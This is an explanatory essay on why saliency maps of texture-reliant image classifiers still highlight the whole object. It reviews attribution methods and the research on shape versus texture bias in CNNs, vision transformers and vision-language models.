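# Why saliency maps of texture-reliant models still highlight the whole object

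## What a heatmap measures and what people read into it

A saliency map, or heatmap, assigns each location in an input image a number for its importance to a model's output. An attribution method computes these numbers, and software usually draws them as a coloured overlay on the original photograph. Researchers use heatmaps to inspect image classifiers, most often convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through layers of small learned filters and output one score per class.

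A heatmap is direct evidence of where in an image a classifier finds support for its label, but not of which property it uses there. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a zebra on grassland "zebra", and the heatmap covers the whole animal but leaves the grass dark. Stripes, black and white colouring, ears, hooves and a horse-like outline all occupy the highlighted region, so a model that used only the stripes could produce much the same map as one that used the outline. A reviewer who concludes from the map that the model "recognises the zebra" is conflating the location of the evidence with the property the model uses. Some models do favour surface pattern. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reported that a standard CNN of the time labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant".

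### How attribution methods compute the numbers

The plain gradient measures how fast the class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters, and took the gradient as the local counterpart of that weight. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, with colour channels *h* and class score *S*, their map is

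$$M_{ij} = \max_h \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijh}} \right|$$

A high value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. Each pixel gets one number, the maximum over red, green and blue, so the map doesn't show which channel it came from.

Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, much as one might multiply a coefficient in a linear model by the value of its feature. According to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), it was meant to make the maps sharper.

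Both methods share a weakness. A score can level off, so that its gradient is zero at the very image under study even though the pixel helped to raise it. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced to deal with this, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image *x′*, usually a black one, to the real image *x*:

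$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The resulting numbers sum to the difference between the model's output *F* on the real image and its output on the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the input pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works backward through the network. Each unit's share is divided among the units that feed it, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same at every layer. LRP can be more similar to the gradient methods than this suggests. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one common LRP rule gives the same result as input times gradient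 when the network's only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

Occlusion measures how far a model's output falls when part of the image is covered. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each picture. In one picture, covering a Pomeranian's face changed the classifier's prediction to "tennis ball", because there was also a ball in the scene. Their question was about place, namely whether a model locates the object or just uses the surrounding context.

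Class activation maps (CAMs) start from the end of the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly one learned visual pattern is present there. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, weighted each grid $f_k$ by its contribution $w_k^c$ to the score of class *c*, added the grids together and enlarged the sum to the size of the image:

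$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented the method as a generalisation of CAM. Grad-CAM obtains the weights by averaging gradients over each grid, so it works on many networks whose architecture does not suit CAM. It then sets negative totals to zero. The enlarged map is blurry because the grids are small, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes.

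All seven procedures produce one number per location. In the CAM formula, for example, that number is a sum over patterns *k*. One pattern might be a stripe and another an ear, but the map doesn't show how much each contributed to the sum.

### Texture, colour and shape

To ask which property a model uses, we need to define the properties, and a practical way is by the image changes they survive. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) pairs each property with a controlled image transformation meant to remove or alter that property while keeping the others.

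Texture is local, repeated surface pattern, and it survives when someone cuts the image into patches and rearranges them. Global shape is an object's outline and the arrangement of its parts, which the same rearrangement destroys. Local shape is the edges, corners and small parts visible within a limited area. It largely survives when the patches are large, because most small parts stay in one piece, but breaks up when the patches are smaller. Colour remains however the patches are arranged.

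| Cue | On the zebra | Change that removes or weakens it | Changes it largely survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | the repeated stripes of the coat | smoothing with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail and keeps strong edges | patch shuffling, greyscale |
| Colour | black and white, no brown | greyscale conversion | patch shuffling, smoothing |
| Global shape | horse-like outline, order of head, trunk and legs | patch shuffling on a 3 × 3 grid | smoothing, greyscale |
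| Local shape | an ear, a hoof, the edge of a single stripe | patch shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid | smoothing, greyscale, coarse shuffling |

These transformations do not separate shape from texture perfectly. Burgert and colleagues tested them on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and scored how much shape and texture remained, with 1 for the unaltered picture. Shuffling on the finer grid left the texture score at 1 and cut the shape score to 0.18. The bilateral filter left the shape score at 0.80 and the texture score at 0.52, so it weakens texture without removing it.

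The definitions also fit the zebra awkwardly. The edge of one stripe counts as local shape, while the repetition of stripes counts as texture. Cutting through the coat disturbs both a little. Greyscale conversion hardly alters a black and white animal, so testing for colour would require tinting the coat instead.

### Reliance and availability

A cue is available in a set of labeled images if a model could predict the label from it, whether or not a given model does. A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes the model's output.

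In an ordinary collection of animal photographs, stripes and body shape both go with the label "zebra", so a classifier could learn to use either or both. Suppose an experimenter repaints the zebra plain brown, leaving its outline intact, and the classifier labels it "horse". The experimenter then cuts the original photograph into nine pieces and shuffles them, and the classifier still labels it "zebra". On this evidence, the classifier relies on the stripes and not on global shape, although it could have learned the outline from the training photographs. Networks can also encode shape information without consistently using it to classify. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in the deeper layers of CNNs.

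Burgert and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a cue by dividing its accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on the originals. A ratio near 1 means the model is nearly as accurate without the cue. The ratio covers a whole set of images, whereas a heatmap concerns a single prediction, and a cue that matters little on average may still determine the prediction for one image.

Redundant cues complicate the measurement. In *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive article from Google PAIR, Bertrand, Pearce and Thain describe a cat-and-dog classifier whose training set had a watermark on half of the cat pictures. They note that such a model may need only the animal or the watermark, not both, to make a prediction. If either is enough, removing one at a time may change nothing, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither.

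### From the map to the conclusion

Written out, the reviewer's reasoning about the zebra has three steps:

1. The map covers the object.
2. Therefore the model uses the object.
3. Therefore it uses what makes the object that object.

The premise that saliency maps of texture-reliant models highlight the whole object depends on the choice of attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, argue that every method makes assumptions, because each builds in its own choice of what to compare the image with or which quantity to distribute. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so a reviewer who had picked a different method might have seen a different map.

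Inferring that a model uses the object because the heatmap covers it assumes that the output depends on the places with high values. Occlusion comes closest to testing this, because it alters a place and measures the change in output, though a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the usual training set. The other methods infer dependence from gradients or activations. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading most attributions as causal effects, which describe what would happen if someone intervened on the input. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, which is weak agreement but better than the rival methods they tried.

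A heatmap can still be good evidence that a network uses a cue when nothing else of interest is in the same place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written with AI assistance, gives the common view that finding where a prediction comes from often shows whether the network got the right answer "for the right reason". In the book's test, a network was trained to tell cats from automobiles, with a small white marker in the top-left corner of every automobile picture. On marked test images, Grad-CAM's peak landed on the marker 100% of the time for this network, and never for a network trained without markers. Nothing else of interest is in that corner, so the location is enough to identify the cue.

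An object's colour and texture occupy the same pixels as the object itself. One of the models in the Google PAIR article relies on the animal's colour, and its maps highlight the face and body, about where a person would expect the evidence to be. Bertrand, Pearce and Thain remark that these maps might do more harm than good, because they could persuade a reader that the model decides on relevant features. The model does use the object in a sense, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that it uses what makes the animal a cat or a dog.

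Some of the papers that introduced the methods encourage this last inference. Bach and colleagues offer heatmaps to human experts as a way to "verify the validity of the classification decision". Selvaraju and colleagues are more cautious about one of their examples, writing that Grad-CAM easily finds the cat but that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To address this, they multiply the map by a finer, pixel-level one, which brings out stripes, pointed ears and eyes. This narrows down the features that might explain the choice but doesn't show which of them mattered, since several are still highlighted together.

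Another case from the same paper is often more persuasive, and it shows that the location a map highlights is not enough to identify the property a network uses. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to separate doctors from nurses, found that its maps highlighted faces and hair, and concluded that it had learned a gender stereotype. A face has many properties besides gender, so the maps alone could not show that the network was using gender. The network's errors and training data supported the conclusion. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

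Readers without such extra evidence tend to decide for themselves what the network used. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps led participants to notice the highlighted features and to name them as important for the outcome. The study also raises the possibility that maps prime people to give less weight to important attributes that aren't highlighted. The chapter *Saliency Maps* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning discusses a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labels "soup bowl". One map highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, and another highlights an egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network may have used the eggs and chopsticks together, or the shape of the bowl plus some ingredients. Molnar concludes that "we just do not know", because there is no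 ground truth to check an explanation against.

In the zebra example, the conclusion also depends on what the reviewer takes a zebra to be. Stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, so a model that uses only stripes could be said to use what makes the animal a zebra. But the same model might also label a striped sofa "zebra", with a heatmap that covers the sofa.

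## What makes a model texture-reliant, and which models are

Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether real classifiers resemble the one that would label a striped sofa "zebra". They test this by altering images and recording how a model's output changes. A cue-conflict test combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which one the model's label matches. A suppression test weakens one cue in ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions about the same networks.

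### Experiments of 2017 and 2018

*Texture and art with deep neural networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2017) reviews work on texture synthesis, in which a CNN helps to generate a new image with the surface pattern of a given photograph but a different arrangement. Networks could still classify these texturised images after the procedure had destroyed the global shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* cites this finding as early evidence that texture is important. It also cites a 2015 result from Gatys and colleagues, in which a linear classifier given only a network's texture statistics was almost as accurate as the full network. These results show that texture is available as a cue in ImageNet photographs, but not how much a network relies on it when the shape is intact.

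Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, with the surface texture of something else, so that shape and texture indicated different labels. One picture had the outline of a camel and the coat of a zebra. VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label in 23 pictures and a lower one in the other 17.

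That narrow margin combines very different results for objects and animals. The shape's label came out ahead for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but for only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A sofa can have any upholstery, whereas a leopard's fur varies little, so training may teach a network to discount texture for furniture but not for animals. Animals also change their outline with every pose. The network was poor at identifying both shape and texture, and its first choice among 1,000 labels matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four. A follow-up paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as networks classifying by texture when the cues conflicted, which is a stronger claim than the counts support.

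Baker and colleagues also tested the networks on silhouettes, which have no texture, and found that the networks used shape, but only local shape. The researchers took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and scrambled their parts. Human accuracy dropped to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the fine detail of the contour and kept the overall form, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed.

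### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known test is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, and CNNs did much worse than people. But such pictures look unlike anything in the training set, so the failures might have had little to do with texture. To keep the images closer to photographs, they then used style transfer, which redraws the content of one picture with the texture of another.

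The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images, including the cat with elephant skin, from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images. These source images came from 16 everyday categories, such as cat, bottle and truck, and all four networks in the study classified all of them correctly. People saw each cue-conflict image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. In their instructions to participants, the researchers said there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. They mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels onto the same 16 categories.

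If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither category drop out of the calculation.

| Observer | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
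| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Even this study did not present texture bias as a fixed property of CNNs. It trained a new ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every image repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface pattern no longer predicted the label. The new network's shape bias was 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. The study suggested that the ordinary training task might be responsible for texture bias, because networks built so that they cannot use global shape also do well on it.

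### Objections to cue conflict

Burgert and colleagues first object that a model's preference for a cue doesn't show that it relies on that cue. When shape and texture conflict, a model may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it depends on the other in ordinary pictures. For example, a network could follow the stripes on a horse painted like a zebra and still recognise ordinary horses mainly by their heads and legs. The forced choice between shape and texture also leaves out colour.

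They also object to the images and the procedure. The texture images contained colour and pieces of shape as well. For man-made categories, Geirhos and colleagues had often used many copies of an object side by side, so a "bottle texture" is full of small bottles. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. The icons participants clicked on showed silhouettes, which may have nudged those who were unsure towards shape.

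*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already linked ResNet-50's texture preference to image backgrounds. It replaced the background of the cue-conflict images with white and then faded the original back in, and the model's preference for texture rose in proportion to the background's visibility.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture in each cue-conflict image. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias score, because a model that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their labels instead of only 16 categories, the first choice matched the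 shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, so the networks recognised neither cue in most images. Texture still matched more often than shape, so these objections cast more doubt on the experiment as a measure of ordinary reliance than on the direction of its result.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with the transformations described earlier: coarse and finer patch shuffling, a bilateral filter and greyscale conversion. They applied each one to 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names, with a button for "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

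The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept. Besides CNNs, it includes vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Swin is a ViT variant that does this within smaller windows, and CLIP learned by matching images to captions.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
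|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 0.795 | 0.217 | 0.761 | 0.859 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| Swin | 0.924 | 0.713 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
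| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28% after the finer shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. They suggest that the cue-conflict result may have reflected this reliance. Their conclusion applies only to local shape, because weakening texture lowered this network's accuracy slightly more than disrupting global shape did.

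Training the same architecture with a newer recipe, which used stronger data augmentation and a longer schedule, raised its score from 0.276 to 0.618 under the finer shuffling. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still scored low despite modern training, so architecture or capacity may also matter.

The average also hides differences between categories. When the researchers repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. The exceptions they list for unusually low reliance on local shape include zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall. However, the bilateral filter may be a poor test of the zebra's stripes because it keeps strong edges, including those of the stripes.

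Burgert and colleagues admit that suppression is only partial and that the cues are interdependent. Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the patches meet, so they ran a control in which they drew those lines onto unshuffled photographs. On an eight-by-eight grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 0.540 of its accuracy with the lines alone and 0.069 with real shuffling, so the lines explain part of the loss but far from all of it. For the ResNet-50 with modern training on a four-by-four grid, the figures were 0.870 and 0.837, so the lines could account for most of the loss. The drawn lines also interrupt some contours, so the control slightly overstates how much of the loss is an artefact.

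The comparison between old and new training is also limited because some modern recipes erase or replace parts of the training images. A network trained this way may cope better with shuffled images whatever cues it uses, a possibility Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

### Medical and satellite images

The same method gave different results outside everyday photography. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. Because these datasets differ in their number of classes, the researchers corrected for guessing:

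$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On this scale, 0 means that the network did no better than chance.

Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Colour carries diagnostic information in stained tissue and in photographs of skin. Weakening texture reduced performance moderately on tissue and blood-cell images, but had little effect on images of retinas and skin lesions.

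In remote sensing, weakening texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets. Many of the classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are surface patterns with no characteristic outline. Colour mattered too, and shape mattered less than in everyday photographs. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet made the remote-sensing models somewhat more dependent on shape and reduced the accuracy loss from suppressing texture or colour by up to 20%. The same architecture can therefore rely on different cues for the same task, depending on what it was trained on first.

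### Is the damage comparable?

Accuracy may fall because the model relies heavily on the cue, or because the transformation destroyed more of the information that any person or model would need. The distinction matters for the suppression study, where the finer shuffling removed much more of the shape than the bilateral filter did of the texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by handcrafted features that involve no neural network, and measured how well those features separate the 16 categories. Their measure of separability, *J*, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a transformation is then

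$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of zero means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as before. Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly and so disrupts shape. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur. On this evidence the CNNs relied more on texture than on shape, the reverse of Burgert's ranking.

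The objection about unequal damage is sound, but the new scale may not be the only cause of the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced the transformations. Four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion at one fixed setting of each, before any matching. Blur is also less selective than the bilateral filter. In their validation, blur reduced one of the two shape measures to 0.567, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee perfect isolation and that the conclusion depends on the transformations, models, dataset and features they chose.

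Kim and colleagues reached a third answer with a different set of images. They made pure shape pictures, with white contours on black, for ten categories such as hourglass and clock, and pure texture pictures, from rearranged patches of surface, for ten others such as strawberry and cheetah. They scored each model by how high it ranked the correct label among all its labels, rather than only by its first choice. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, which is almost perfectly balanced, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the test compares recognition of some objects by shape with recognition of different objects by texture, so it doesn't compare the two cues for the same object.

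Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert's method. They applied it to ResNet-50 models trained with four strategies meant to make them favour shape, and it detected no significant change for two of the four. This is evidence against the method only if the training worked, which is hard to establish without a measure that everyone accepts.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

In both suppression studies, transformers generally lost less accuracy than CNNs, but the pattern varied among them. Jiang and colleagues tested blur and distortion at one fixed setting each, and found that a transformer trained on ImageNet kept 73% of its accuracy under blur and 78% under distortion. DeiT3, another transformer, kept more under blur (93%) than under distortion (85%), while CLIP kept nearly the same under both (85% and 86%). Burgert and colleagues found that their plain ViT closely resembled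 the ResNet-50 with modern training, which is evidence against treating transformers as shape-based by design.

Training with language seems to shift models towards shape. CLIP was the closest to people in Burgert's table. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, but also in DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders mostly followed texture on a new cue-conflict set, while encoders trained with language guidance relied much more on shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), cue-conflict results varied strongly between object categories, much as they did for animals and man-made objects in 2018.

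A transformer can also contain shape information that may not affect its labels. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested for this information with probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. For many models, probes that separated objects from backgrounds in natural images worked almost as well after both were filled with random textures or colours. This shows that those models contain information about the figure's shape, but not whether they use it to choose a label.

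*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models, which are conversational models that accept images, on full-colour pictures and then on plain silhouettes of the same objects. On pictures of Pokémon, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79% to 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78% to 23%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed, going from 27.6% to 27.4%. Across 16 open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 41% to 6% on ImageNet objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a collection of thin objects.

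Baranwal and colleagues call the fall a "Texture Bias Cliff" and describe it as universal, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for thin objects contradict this. A silhouette lacks colour, shading, background and internal contours as well as texture, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing texture caused the fall. Baranwal and colleagues say that shrinking the silhouettes to 200 pixels may have caused some of the errors. The proprietary models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

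### What "texture-reliant" can safely mean

"Texture-reliant" can safely describe a measured property of one trained model on one task, under a stated change to the image. It is not a safe description of all convolutional networks, because retraining on repainted pictures turned a texture-following ResNet-50 into a shape-following one. A texture-reliant model can also use other features. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but by the same test it relies even more on local shape.

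For a reviewer looking at a heatmap of a zebra, a texture-reliance result for that particular model and class is more useful than the architecture's general reputation. If no such result exists, the reviewer can alter the picture and run the model again.

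## Why texture and colour evidence fills the object's outline

In a photograph, an object's visible texture and colour fill the area inside its outline. A network that collects evidence from small patches of surface will find it all over the object and little of it elsewhere. A heatmap of that evidence therefore has the object's outline, even if the network cannot tell one outline from another. CAM shows this most clearly, because its map breaks down the class score by location.

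### The class score as an average over locations

Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean over all *N* grid cells. A linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the results. Both steps consist only of adding and of multiplying by constants, so their order makes no difference:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

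The class score is therefore the mean of the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues derived this with sums instead of means and left out the bias, a constant not tied to any location. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) notes that the same equivalence holds for standard networks such as ResNet. For networks of this kind, Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display.

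Each number in the map is one cell's contribution to the score, summed over the patterns *k*. Suppose a zebra classifier gives its stripe pattern a weight of 1 and its ear pattern a weight of 2. A cell on the flank with a stripe activation of 4 and no ear activation gets the value 4. A cell on the head with an ear activation of 2 and no stripe activation also gets 4, so the two cells have the same colour in the overlay.

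The network still contains the separate contributions. *TextCAM* (2025) uses the pattern weights to generate a verbal description to accompany the map. *Soft-CAM* (2025) instead changes a medical image classifier so that it computes its prediction directly from the average of its evidence maps. This ties the map closely to the prediction, but each location still has only one number per class.

Average pooling may also encourage a network to spread its evidence over the object. Zhou and colleagues explain that a mean rises with every additional cell that contains evidence, whereas a maximum depends only on the strongest cell. They trained GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling and drew a box around the largest highlighted region. The two versions classified about equally well, but average pooling located objects slightly better. When the network had five guesses, its localisation error was 43.0%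 with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. For a texture detector, the additional cells are those that show more of the animal's coat. A network can therefore do well on this kind of localisation test without using the outline.

### What happens when the patches move

Suppose that the evidence in each cell depends only on the image patch $p_i$ at that location. The score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(p_i)$$

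where *e* is the evidence that one patch provides. Shuffling the patches changes the order of the terms but not their sum, so the model gives a shuffled zebra the same score as an intact one. It has no access to global shape.

The heatmap of the intact photograph still looks like a zebra because the value of *e* is high wherever there is striped coat, and those patches sit next to one another in the form of a zebra. In the shuffled picture, the same high values would be scattered across the frame. The outline in the heatmap therefore comes from the photograph, not from anything the model has learned about outlines.

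Colour works the same way. If *e* is high for orange patches, the map of a goldfish in a green pond has the goldfish's outline. The argument holds only if the cue covers most of the object and is rare in the background, and the evidence is at least roughly local.

### Two models with the same map

A small example allows an exact comparison between a texture model and a shape model. Each cell in a 4 × 4 grid has two inputs. One is 1 if part of an object occupies the cell, and the other is 1 if the cell is striped. A crude striped animal fills six cells, with four in a row for the head and trunk and two below them for the legs.

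The texture model counts striped cells wherever they are. The shape model compares the occupied cells with a template, which consists of the six cells where the animal stands:

$$T = \tfrac{1}{6}\, n_{\text{striped}} \qquad\qquad S = \tfrac{1}{6}\, n_{\text{inside}} - \tfrac{1}{10}\, n_{\text{outside}}$$

Here $n_{\text{inside}}$ and $n_{\text{outside}}$ are the numbers of occupied cells inside and outside the template. Both models give the animal a score of 1.

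Under input times gradient, the texture model's gradient is 1/6 for the striped input of every cell. Multiplying by the input leaves 1/6 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The shape model's gradient is 1/6 inside the template and −1/10 outside it, but the cells outside are empty, so multiplying by their input of 0 removes the penalty. Occlusion sets both inputs of a cell to 0. Blanking any cell of the animal lowers either model's score by 1/6, and blanking an empty cell changes nothing. Both methods therefore produce the same map for both models:

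$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 \\ \tfrac16 & 0 & 0 & \tfrac16 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two methods agree here because the models are linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* expresses the effect of occluding a single input as the input's value times the average gradient between zero and that value. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so this average equals the gradient at any point.

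Changing the picture separates the models at once:

| Picture | Texture model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Original animal | 1 | 1 |
| Three of its cells moved outside the template | 1 | 0.2 |
| Stripes removed, same cells occupied | 0 | 1 |

The 0.2 comes from three cells inside the template and three outside it, or 3/6 − 3/10.

The plain gradient also distinguishes the two models. For the texture model it is 1/6 in all 16 cells, because a stripe anywhere would raise the score, so the map is uniform and doesn't show the animal. For the shape model its absolute value is 1/6 inside the template and 1/10 outside, so the template stands out. The plain gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the other two methods measure what the present contents contribute compared with a blank. The identity therefore holds for only some attribution methods. In a real CNN the gradient varies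 with the image, so a texture-reliant network would not normally produce a uniform gradient map.

If the example kept the two inputs of each cell apart instead of adding them together, the texture model's attributions would all belong to the striped input and the shape model's to the occupied one. A photograph has only pixels, though, and a pixel on the flank is part of both the stripes and the animal's body.

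The model's linearity matters more. Suppose the texture model reaches its full score of 1 with three striped cells, and more add nothing. Blanking one of the six then leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives 0 everywhere, and input times gradient does too. Starting from a blank grid, integrated gradients still gives 1/6 to each striped cell, because it includes the first half of the path, where the score is rising. A real network with redundant evidence could therefore produce an object-shaped map under one method and an empty map under another.

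### A general result about shared attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under much broader conditions, models can share an attribution and still behave differently. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Completeness is the summing property described earlier. A method is linear in their sense if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions.

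The theorem applies to any image, any of its features, any way the output could respond to small changes in that feature, and any attribution value. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably complex neural networks, some model combines that response with that attribution. The proof relies on the fact that the attribution also depends on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which is usually far from the image. One can therefore alter the model far from the image until the attribution takes the desired value, without changing how the model behaves near the image. As a result, no test based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result than random guessing about how the model responds to small changes in the feature.

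The theorem concerns which models are possible, and training might rarely produce the problematic ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore retrained ten networks per dataset and tested the attributions on 20 examples each. On image data, every method they tried, including the plain gradient, was about as good as random guessing, although they also prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Their features were single pixels, which are very different from stripes or outlines, and the theorem does not cover Grad-CAM. It supports the conclusion drawn from the grid but does not prove it for texture and shape. They recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

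Similar maps are common in practice too. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes heatmaps that usually highlight a bird's head or upper body, whatever the species. The maps are almost identical, so a reader can only guess whether a colour, a texture or the shape of a body part decided the label. *Feature salience* (2026) compared models trained with and without an informative watermark and found no notable difference in how much attribution the watermark received. It explains this result by the watermark's brightness or contrast, a different cause from the one in the grid example.

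### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks that cannot use global shape by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. Each cell of the last layer then depends on a patch of at most 9 × 9, 17 × 17 or 33 × 33 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The network classifies every patch separately and averages the results. The page accompanying their code, *bag of local features models*, describes this as equivalent to splitting the image into individual patches.

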